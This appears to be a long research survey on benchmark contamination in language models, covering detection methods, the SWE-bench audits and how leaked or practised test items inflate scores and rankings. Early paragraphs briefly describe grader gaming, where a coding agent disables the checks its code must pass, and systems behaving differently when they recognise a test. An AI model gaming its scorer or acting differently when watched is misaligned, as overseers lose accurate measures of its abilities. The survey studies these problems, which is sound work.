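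Practice can change MMLU scores without any leak. Newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same computing budget when choosing from four listed options. When the testers instead checked which answer each model found the most likely continuation of the question, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models were better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more. Changing the format exposed this, but new names and numbers would not have, because a model good at multiple choice stays good at it when such details change. A check for distributional contamination can therefore miss the effects of practice on any feature of the test that the tester does not vary.

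Tampering with the scorer is a different failure. Hamin and Edelman call it grader gaming and give the example of a coding agent that disables the checks its program is supposed to pass. Angulo and colleagues distinguish it from acquired contamination by whether the agent's action changed what it knew about the answer or how the scorer treated an answer already given. The two need different remedies, because cutting off an agent's internet access doesn't stop it from manipulating the scorer.

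A system may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This is not contamination, because no information about the answers has leaked, but the score may still be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that if the task itself makes the system suspicious, and the system will face the same tasks in real use, it will probably be just as suspicious there, so the test remains reasonably representative. An artificial environment that reveals the test is a greater concern.

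### How reliably people can apply the categories

Angulo and colleagues had two outsiders apply the taxonomy to 41 documents, including benchmark papers and developers' reports on their models. They recorded whether each document addressed each of the five kinds of contamination and three other items, such as how the testers had elicited the model's performance. Agreement was measured on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On the 29 documents used for the main comparison, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21.

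For some categories, these figures look worse than they are. The coders agreed on 79% of documents for derivative contamination, but the score was still 0.00 because hardly any document mentioned it. Two people who almost always answer "absent" will agree most of the time by chance, and the statistic doesn't count chance agreement. The score therefore doesn't show whether the coders would agree about documents that did discuss derivative contamination.

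For acquired contamination, the coders agreed on only 55% of documents. A second statistic that allows for rare categories was also low, so rarity doesn't explain the disagreement. After both coders had received the same written clarification, 18 disagreements remained, and ten of these were about whether the category applied to the evaluation at all. Angulo and colleagues have since written stricter rules for the boundaries, but nobody has tested them yet.

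The exercise was also too narrow to test the taxonomy, because the coders judged what documents disclosed, not whether a model's score was contaminated or by which route. No one has yet tried the five categories on a broad set of known cases, and some cases, such as semantic duplicates, will probably be hard to classify. The taxonomy also leaves out contamination involving images and other media.

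Even a correct contamination label would not show how much the exposure affected a model's score. *LeakScale* (2026) argues that the effect of exposure needs to be estimated separately from whether it occurred, because the effect depends on the model, the benchmark, the route of exposure and the scoring method. A model may have been trained on an item once among trillions of words and retained nothing of it.

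## How contamination is detected

A developer can search its own training text for benchmark items. Outsiders rarely have that text, so they look for signs of exposure in the probabilities the model gives to words, the details it can recite, or a drop in its score on a new test. Most of these signs can have other causes, and a model that trained on the test may show none of them.

### Searching the training text

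The most direct method looks for word sequences that a benchmark item shares with the training data. A program cuts the item into overlapping sequences of *n* words, called n-grams, looks each one up in the training data, and applies a rule for how much overlap counts as contamination. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules several developers used. For GPT-3, one shared 13-word sequence was enough. For PaLM, 70% of an item's 8-word sequences had to appear in the training data. The Llama 2 team marked individual tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes, as contaminated if they fell inside a matching sequence of more than 10 tokens.

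Small edits can defeat such rules, and translating a question leaves no word sequences to match. A 20-word question contains eight 13-word sequences and thirteen 8-word ones. Changing the tenth word breaks all eight of the longer sequences and leaves only five of the shorter ones (38%) intact, so neither the GPT-3 rule nor the PaLM rule flags the question.

Looser matching rules catch more edited copies but also flag text that was not copied. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) examined held-out documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text. On average, 32.5% of the 7-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training portion, as did 76.9% of those in computer code. Even a genuine match can prove little. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister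 and colleagues (2023) point out that the reading test SQuAD contains passages from Wikipedia. A search will find those passages in most training sets, whether or not the questions leaked.

Outsiders who can't see the training data can search the web for the test questions. Reddy and Karmakar took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, searched for the opening of each question and checked the top five results. They flagged a question if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-word sequences. 13.8% of the 513 questions met both conditions. But a developer may have filtered those pages out of the training data, and five search results are a tiny sample of what a model may have been trained on.

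### Low-probability words

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and training raises the probabilities of the text it trains on. Detectors known as membership inference attacks use this to guess whether a model has seen a text. Shi and colleagues proposed one of the best known, Min-K% probability. It assumes that unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, and that text from the training data contains fewer of them. The score is

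$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x_i \in S} \log p\left(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}\right),$$

where $x$ is the text and $S$ is the K% of its tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. In a ten-token sentence with K set at 20, only the two least likely tokens count. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.02, the score is about −4.3. If they are 0.2 and 0.3, it is about −1.4. The tester picks a threshold and treats any text that scores above it as seen.

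Shi and colleagues tested the method on 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen, and 394 older pages, which they probably had seen. The average AUC, the measure also used for ADeLe's predictions, was 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. A simpler detector that averages over all the tokens reached 0.67.

This test is flawed because the two sets of pages also differ in date. A model trained in 2022 will predict a page about 2023 poorly even if it has seen few of the older pages. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers could separate "seen" from "unseen" texts in published tests of this kind without using the model. Duan and colleagues removed the date difference by drawing both groups from the Pile. Against a model with 12 billion parameters, Min-K% then had an AUC of 0.52 on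 Wikipedia articles and 0.53 on scientific papers. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that the AUC of Min-K% ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on which random subset of the Pile was used. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that the method also tends to misclassify unseen text made of common words as seen, because any model can predict such text easily.

Min-K% did much better when Shi and colleagues planted benchmark items in a small training set. They mixed 200 items from each of several benchmarks into a set of 27 million tokens, trained a model on it for one pass, and got an average AUC of 0.86. But that set is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, the initial stage of a model's training. The result also depended on how much each training step changed the model. With steps a tenth as large, the AUC for one benchmark dropped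 from 0.91 to 0.64.

### One document or a whole collection

These weak results could mean that the detectors are poor, or that a single exposure leaves little to detect. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tested a detector that uses much more compute, because it compares the suspect model with reference models trained for the purpose. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

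Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, created nearly ideal conditions for detection. They used OLMo 2 1B, whose developer publishes its training data and recipe. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's pretraining with the chosen documents swapped in. The official model had seen the same data except for the swaps, so it served as a control.

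For documents inserted once, detectors without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance. Comparison with the official model raised the AUC to 0.767, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it caught only 3.8% of the seen ones. At those rates, a tester checking a 1,000-item benchmark with 100 leaked items would correctly flag about four items and wrongly flag nine. An outsider would not have such a good reference model, so a list of supposedly leaked items based on this kind of evidence deserves little trust.

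Contamination is much easier to detect when many documents are tested together. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the inserted documents as a group had been in the training data, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. A benchmark with hundreds of items should therefore be easier to investigate than a single question. Repetition also makes detection easier, and most of the scientific papers became individually detectable between four and eight exposures. The tester still needs comparison items of the same difficulty that were definitely not in the training data, and these rarely exist for a public benchmark.

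### Published order against shuffled order

Oren and colleagues found a way to do without comparison items. Most benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order, so any other order would have been equally likely before publication. Statisticians call such a list exchangeable. A model that has never seen the benchmark has no reason to favour the published order, whereas a model trained on the file may have learned which item follows which. The basic test has four steps:

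1. Join the items in their published order and record the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text.
2. Shuffle the items and record it again, $m$ times in all.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds more probable than the published one, and call that number $k$.
4. Calculate $p = (k+1)/(m+1)$.

If the model assigns none of 99 shuffled versions a higher likelihood than the published one, $p$ is 0.01. For a model that never saw the benchmark, the published order is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it comes first only 1% of the time. The test therefore guarantees a limit on false positives, which Min-K% does not. If a tester reports contamination only when $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the probability of flagging an unexposed model is at most $\alpha$, regardless of how the model works.

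Very small values of $p$ would require a huge number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It divides the benchmark into blocks and shuffles the items only within each block. For block $i$, it calculates

$$s_i = \log p(\text{published order}) - \text{average of } \log p(\text{shuffled orders}),$$

and a t-test then checks whether the average of the $s_i$ is above zero. The guarantee for this version is approximate and assumes that the items are independent draws from one source.

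To check how many leaks their test would catch, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets that they had deliberately added. The faster version of the test gave a $p$-value below one in ten billion for every set that appeared at least ten times. For the three sets that appeared once, it gave 0.16, 0.48 and 0.46, which are not evidence of contamination. Detection became reliable at around four copies. The test also misses paraphrases and leaked source material. It would miss items that a developer shuffled before training, too, because it looks for a preference for their original order.

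The guarantee fails if the published order carries meaning. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's test files were not exchangeable, and set those aside. On eight benchmarks and four widely used models, they found little sign of verbatim leakage. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, was borderline given how many tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in every model it checked except one. One of the benchmarks it flagged, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If questions about the same passage are next to each other in the file, even a model that has never seen them may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

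### Asking for withheld details

A tester can also try to make the model recite the benchmark. One approach gives the model the name of a dataset and asks for examples from it. Another supplies the first half of an item and compares the model's continuation with the real second half. A third, called TS-Guessing, hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Knowledge of the subject can lead to the correct answer, but usually not to the exact wording of a wrong one. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models often filled in the hidden option correctly.

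Reddy and Karmakar gave six models this test on their 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time. A second test hid one long word in the question, and the models restored it 47.4% of the time. Reddy and Karmakar then combined the second test with a looser version of the first, which accepted any answer that shared half its words with the hidden option. They flagged 72.5% of the questions this way and concluded that the models had memorised the vast majority of them.

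That conclusion depends on their assumption that a model without exposure would almost never succeed. They put the chance of restoring a hidden word at about 0.002%, which is right for a word picked at random from a large vocabulary. But context greatly narrows the choice, and almost anyone can complete "the powerhouse of the ______ is the mitochondrion". Wrong options can also be guessable. If three of the options are "north", "south" and "east", the fourth is clearly "west".

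DeepSeek-R1's results look more like a scoring problem than memorisation. It never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, but it had the highest rate of partial matches, at 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this pattern as an unusual form of memorisation. However, the model answered only 29.2% of a separate sample of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests that the scoring software did not read its answers reliably. A long reply can also share many words with a hidden option by chance. Running the same probes on newly written questions would show how often these models succeed without exposure, and only a rate well above that would be good evidence of a leak.

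A long verbatim quotation from a benchmark is convincing evidence that the model was trained on it, because guessing can't explain the match. Failure to quote an item is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, since the model may refuse to recite the text or may have memorized enough to answer the item but not enough to quote it.

### Old tests against new ones

The last method needs nothing but scores. A tester writes new questions in the style of a published benchmark and compares the results. If the old questions leaked and the new ones are equally hard, the model should do worse on the new ones. The measured gap has several parts, though:

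$$\text{gap} = \text{effect of exposure} + \text{difference in difficulty} + \text{chance}.$$

A single model's lower score on a new test doesn't show whether the model was exposed to the old test or the new one is harder. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old test and 70% on the new one. If models that finished training before the old test came out also lose 7 points, the new test is probably about 7 points harder, and exposure accounts for only 3. Scores can fall without any exposure, as they did on the rebuilt image tests, where every model scored lower even though none had trained on the old tests.

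GSM1k, from 2024, is the cleanest early comparison for language models. It consists of new school mathematics problems that people wrote to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models at the time scored almost as well. If the new problems were just harder, all the models should have done worse, so the uneven pattern suggests that some families had been exposed to GSM8K problems or had practiced heavily on similar ones. This isn't proof, because the strongest models may have been able to handle slightly harder problems without scoring much lower.

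GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered models' scores, and adding an irrelevant clause lowered them much further. The first drop could come from memorised solutions, but also from harder arithmetic if the new numbers were less convenient. The second is even weaker evidence of contamination, because an irrelevant clause can confuse a model that has never seen the original problem.

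MMLU-CF is a version of the much broader MMLU, rebuilt with strict measures against contamination. Reddy and Karmakar note that scores fell and the ranking of models changed. But MMLU-CF also uses different questions and replaces some answer options with "None of the other choices", which makes elimination harder. Those changes could lower scores and reorder models without any leak, so this gap is the hardest of the three to interpret.

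Later comparisons also leave it unclear how much of a change in score comes from contamination and how much from changes in the questions' difficulty. Gan and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4's success fell steeply on medium and hard competition problems published after its training data ended. The new problems can't have leaked directly into that data, but they may have been harder than the old ones. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions in two ways. The average score of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on plain paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the new version described key people or things instead of naming them. An indirect description adds a step to the problem, so some of the second drop may come from the added difficulty. GPT-4o itself gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, perhaps because its own wording was easier for it to process.

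A model may be contaminated even if it scores almost as well on reworded questions as on the originals. *LeakScale* deliberately gave models leaked information and found that much of their advantage remained after the questions were reworded. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* that a test rebuilt with new questions can also leak as soon as its creators release it.

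### Why reasoning models are harder to check

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on worked answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, such as those with a correct final result. This is how developers produce most reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

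In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, to the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the other half for comparison. Detection worked reasonably well at first, with an AUC of 0.89 for the best detector, which uses a reference model, and 0.75 for one based on average probability. After a short round of reinforcement learning on other questions, these fell to 0.80 and 0.61.

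Much of the evidence of contamination faded after reinforcement learning, but the model's score remained inflated. Before reinforcement learning, the contaminated model scored almost 9 points higher than a cleanly trained one. Afterwards, its lead was 5 points over a model trained cleanly in both stages. Wang and colleagues understate this decline by comparing the final model with a clean one that had received no reinforcement learning.

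Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a safeguard in common reinforcement learning methods that stops unusual answers from changing the model too much in one step. A model's correct answers vary more on unseen questions, so clipping removes more of the unusual ones and training relies more on the ordinary ones. Those ordinary answers then become more probable, and because their probability has more room to rise on unseen questions than on questions the model already knows, the difference that detectors rely on shrinks. Without clipping, the AUC of the probability-based detector fell by 0.02 instead of 0.14.

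Detection was even worse when contamination came at the end of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions. One model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet nearly all detectors performed close to chance. The models had become more confident on the unseen half of each benchmark too, so the seen half no longer stood out. The detectors also lacked access to the solutions used in training, which a real developer would not publish.

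Test questions can also leak into reinforcement learning. The model then practises on the questions without copying a fixed text, so no particular wording should have a suspiciously high probability. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Min-K% and similar detectors performed close to chance here. The paper's alternative, Self-Critique, prompts the model to solve a problem and then to solve it again in a different way, and records the model's uncertainty at every token of each answer. If the two patterns of uncertainty are very similar, the model seems to be repeating the same reasoning path, and the method treats the question as leaked.

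Across four sets of mathematics and logic problems, Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another. That is better than the alternatives, but too weak to show that a particular question leaked. Two of the sets were single years of the AIME exam, with only 30 questions each. This kind of leak may also inflate scores less. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, brief reinforcement learning on the test questions raised scores no more clearly than the same training on other questions.

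Further training doesn't always erase the evidence. Banaei and colleagues put both their altered model and the official version through the complete official recipe, including fine-tuning and two stages of reinforcement learning. On average, 89% of the difference in probability between inserted and held-out documents remained. They had a big advantage over an ordinary investigator because they could compare two models with identical later training and score the exact text they had inserted. They also inserted their documents during pretraining, whereas Wang and colleagues leaked theirs during fine-tuning, just before reinforcement learning. Together, the two studies suggest that traces of contamination can survive in a form that outsiders have no good way to detect.

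### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, used recall prompts and found faulty scoring as well as leaks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected the 138 of 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

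They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, the tests for one problem from the code-checking tool Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features that the description didn't mention. One of these problems came from a code change that repaired three separate faults, but its description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

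The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a strong model often failed them, so it does not estimate the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. The 82 problems found to be flawed make up about 16% of the 500. If the rest were sound, a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84%. The slow progress near 81% may therefore have been due more to this ceiling than to the models.

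The evidence of leakage came from a separate investigation. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each problem over up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 varying its approach. Because GPT-5 had access to the official fix, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed it.

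All three models reproduced material from at least some problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix when given part of one problem's description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from the changed code. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix when given only the problem's identification number.

This is far stronger evidence than a restored word in an MMLU question, but it doesn't establish where the models learned the material. The problems come from popular open-source projects, so a model could have learned a fix from the project's own history without being trained on the benchmark itself. Keeping SWE-bench private would not have prevented that. OpenAI also published only selected transcripts and didn't say how many problems each model could recall, so the transcripts don't show how much of any score came from memory.

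A leak normally raises a model's score, while an overly strict test lowers it by failing good solutions. On some SWE-bench problems, the two combined. If a test requires a name that the description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where a better programmer without that memory fails. OpenAI reported evidence that, for this reason, models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it.

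In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning had found fewer and milder leaks in that benchmark, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

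Some of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and descriptions that omitted requirements. Others were misleading descriptions and tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Unlike the overly strict tests in the first audit, thin tests raise scores. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points on the sound ones, so at least 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks.

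That calculation can't be used to detect leaks, because a model can pass a weak test without having seen the fix. The second audit checked for faulty tasks and did not measure contamination. The 57-point rise could come from better programming, practice on similar tasks, remembered code or lenient tests, and nobody has established how much each contributed.

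## How much prior exposure changes scores and rankings

A leak can raise a score only on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong. If 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions leaked, and the model would have answered 80 of those 100 correctly anyway, the leak can have added at most 2 percentage points. Measuring the effect requires knowing how the same model would have scored without the exposure. Outsiders can't find this out for commercial models, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately add test questions to the training data.

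### Answers that a model can only remember

Divyansh Singh's *LeakScale* uses tasks with answers that no model could work out. In one, the model has to complete a Python function that keeps every record whose value reaches a threshold. The prompt lists four possible thresholds (3, 5, 7 and 9) and includes a meaningless code. A private registry that Singh made up for the experiment pairs each code with one threshold. A model that has never seen the registry can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

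Singh generated 2,048 tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL, and divided the tasks in each language into two balanced groups, A and B. For each model and language, Singh then trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a finished model), adapter A on the registry entries for group A and adapter B on those for group B. Each entry appeared 64 times, mixed with the same unrelated material for both adapters.

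Every task $f$ in the set $F$ then had one adapter that had seen its answer and one that had not. If $\bar{Y}_f$ is the share of attempts at task $f$ that an adapter gets right, the effect of exposure is the average difference between the two:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\left(\bar{Y}_f^{\,\text{exposed}} - \bar{Y}_f^{\,\text{unexposed}}\right).$$

If the exposed adapter gets a task right in 6 of 16 attempts and the unexposed adapter in 4 of 16, that task contributes a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Both adapters attempt the same task, so its difficulty cancels out. Comparisons between old and new tests don't control for difficulty in this way.

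Exposure raised accuracy for both models in both languages, by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model and language | Original task | Reworded task | Task with renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | +3.2 | +3.2 | +3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | +7.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | +10.7 | +10.3 | +5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | +4.3 | +4.1 | +4.5 |

None of the 95% intervals includes zero. Dividing each gain by the 75 points between guessing and a perfect score gives a rough idea of how much the models retained. The largest gain matches a model that learned 14% of the entries and guessed the rest, and the smallest corresponds to about 4%. That seems low after 64 repetitions, but Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and a stronger setting might well have produced larger gains.

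Memorized answers could explain the gains after rewording, since all three versions of a task contain the same code, which is all a model needs to recall the answer.

The experiment shows that exposure can raise scores, but the gain on a real benchmark could be larger or smaller than in this experiment. The registry entries are arbitrary, like telephone numbers, whereas a leaked mathematics solution is related to material the model has already learned. That may make the solution easier to retain, which would increase the gain, but the model might also have solved the problem without it, which would reduce the gain.

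### How many copies it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied how benchmark leaks into pretraining data, where a benchmark is normally a tiny part of the text, affect scores in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Models that saw ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as models that saw none, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies.

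These counts don't carry over to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens, so 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 100 copies would make up about 0.001%.

Even a single copy changed the probabilities that the models gave to the official solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model's average error in predicting those solutions, $\mathcal{L}$, and fitted the curve

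$$\mathcal{L} = E + C_0\, C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training. They estimated $E$, $C_0$ and $\alpha$ separately for each number of copies. $E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited computing, and for models that had never seen the test it was 3.59. Almost every model that had seen even one copy already had a lower error than that. Extrapolating to unlimited computing from such small models is risky, but one copy clearly affected the probabilities long before it affected the scores. A detector that relies on probabilities could therefore flag a leak that had made no difference to the score.

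To get credit on MATH, a model must write out a whole solution, and a memorised solution can go wrong at any point. If a model recalls each token with probability 0.99, it reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found this effect when a model picked words at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the likeliest word. For the largest model, after training on 316 copies of the solutions, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of around 400.

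Heavy exposure can overcome the protection that long solutions offer, because a model's predictions grow more certain as it recites a solution it has memorised. Its error at the $t$-th token falls roughly as $e + a\,t^{-b}$. If $e$ is close to zero and $b$ is above 1, the total error stays bounded however long the solution is, and the model has a fair chance of reciting all of it. Multiple-choice tests offer less protection because the memorised answer may be a single letter.

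When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to 0.04% or less, no matter how many copies were in the training data. In *LeakScale*, the code that identified the answer survived the rewording, whereas in MATH the wording itself was the cue, which explains the apparent conflict between the two results. The MATH models were also too small to solve competition problems any other way. A larger model might combine a partly memorized solution with mathematical reasoning and keep more of the advantage from prior exposure.

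### What later training removes

Further training can also reduce the effect of earlier contamination. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) describes a model with 124 million parameters that was trained on benchmark questions early on. Its accuracy on them jumped, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining training. In the same set of experiments, with enough training data, even questions that had appeared 12 times made no significant difference to the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect on MATH, where extra training on fresh text made heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the solutions, although it improved uncontaminated models.

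These results are the best evidence that a stray copy of a benchmark in a huge web crawl often has little effect. They are less reassuring about leaks late in training, because the model then sees little new text that could make it forget the benchmark. When Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions, one gained almost 12 points.

Fine-tuning a model that has already seen a test can improve or worsen its performance on that test. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate set of practice problems. Models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test became better at predicting its solutions, while models that had seen more than ten became worse. The heavily contaminated models also learned some mathematics from fine-tuning, but apparently not enough to make up for the memorised text they forgot.

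### Training items that match in meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and 1% of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which match a test item in meaning rather than wording. Software retrieved the training examples most similar to each test item, and a language model then judged which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming. No single standard filter for removing test items caught more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates.

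To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and then tested it on both halves. They did this for the short programming tasks of MBPP, for MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, and for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a range where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate:

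| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen half | Exact copies: unseen half | Semantic duplicates: seen half | Semantic duplicates: unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

On MuSR, Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on both halves, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. The training examples included worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and Olmo 3 may have learned from them how to approach this type of story.

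Results differed on the other two benchmarks, ZebraLogic and MBPP. Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised accuracy, and the most heavily altered duplicates lowered it by more than 8 points. This test was flawed because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a mistake its developers have since fixed. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly on the half of the benchmark they came from, while semantic duplicates helped on both halves and also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. At least in programming, some of the training seems to have taught a skill that transferred to other problems.

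Topical similarity alone did not have this effect. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on the most similar non-duplicate examples, its scores on MuSR and MBPP hardly changed, and its accuracy on ZebraLogic fell to 22.9%.

A developer's fine-tuning data would never consist entirely of duplicates of one benchmark, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often duplicates occur naturally. Their estimate was about 4 duplicates of any given test item in every 10,000 training examples. They mixed duplicates of MuSR items into ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than they did after training without the duplicates.

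That figure probably overstates the effect on MuSR in practice. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are common on the web, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Duplicating 125 items at once also meant that 5% of the fine-tuning data matched a single benchmark. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. The experiment is more informative about benchmarks whose items are as common online as MBPP's.

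### When exposure reverses a ranking

An inflated score does not always change which model comes first. Suppose that on a clean test model A would score 80% and model B 70%. Half the items then leak to both developers, and each model remembers the answers to 80% of the leaked items that it would otherwise have got wrong. A clean score $s$ becomes

$$s' = s + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times (1 - s) = s + 0.4\,(1 - s).$$

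A's score rises from 80% to 88% and B's from 70% to 82%. B gains more because it had more wrong answers to correct, but A is still ahead.

If the items instead leak only to B's developer, A stays at 80%, B still reaches 82%, and the ranking reverses. The order changes whenever B's gain exceeds A's by more than the original gap. Rankings are therefore most vulnerable at the top of a leaderboard, where a point or two may separate the leading models. Even equal exposure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the inflation depends on a model's scale, as Angulo and colleagues note.

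### Giving every model the same practice

Unequal practice can distort a ranking in the same way even if no items leak. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined this in 56 base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning. They split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from about then onwards began to mention practices such as adding instructions and model answers to the pretraining data. To compare models trained with different amounts of computing, they fitted

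$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing used in pretraining, $c$ marks the point where models start to do better than guessing, and $r$ is the accuracy of guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead for the same computing. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

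Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data before each test. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved much more, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

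The researchers also produced the gap themselves by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. The gap disappeared again when the researchers fine-tuned both groups on that material.

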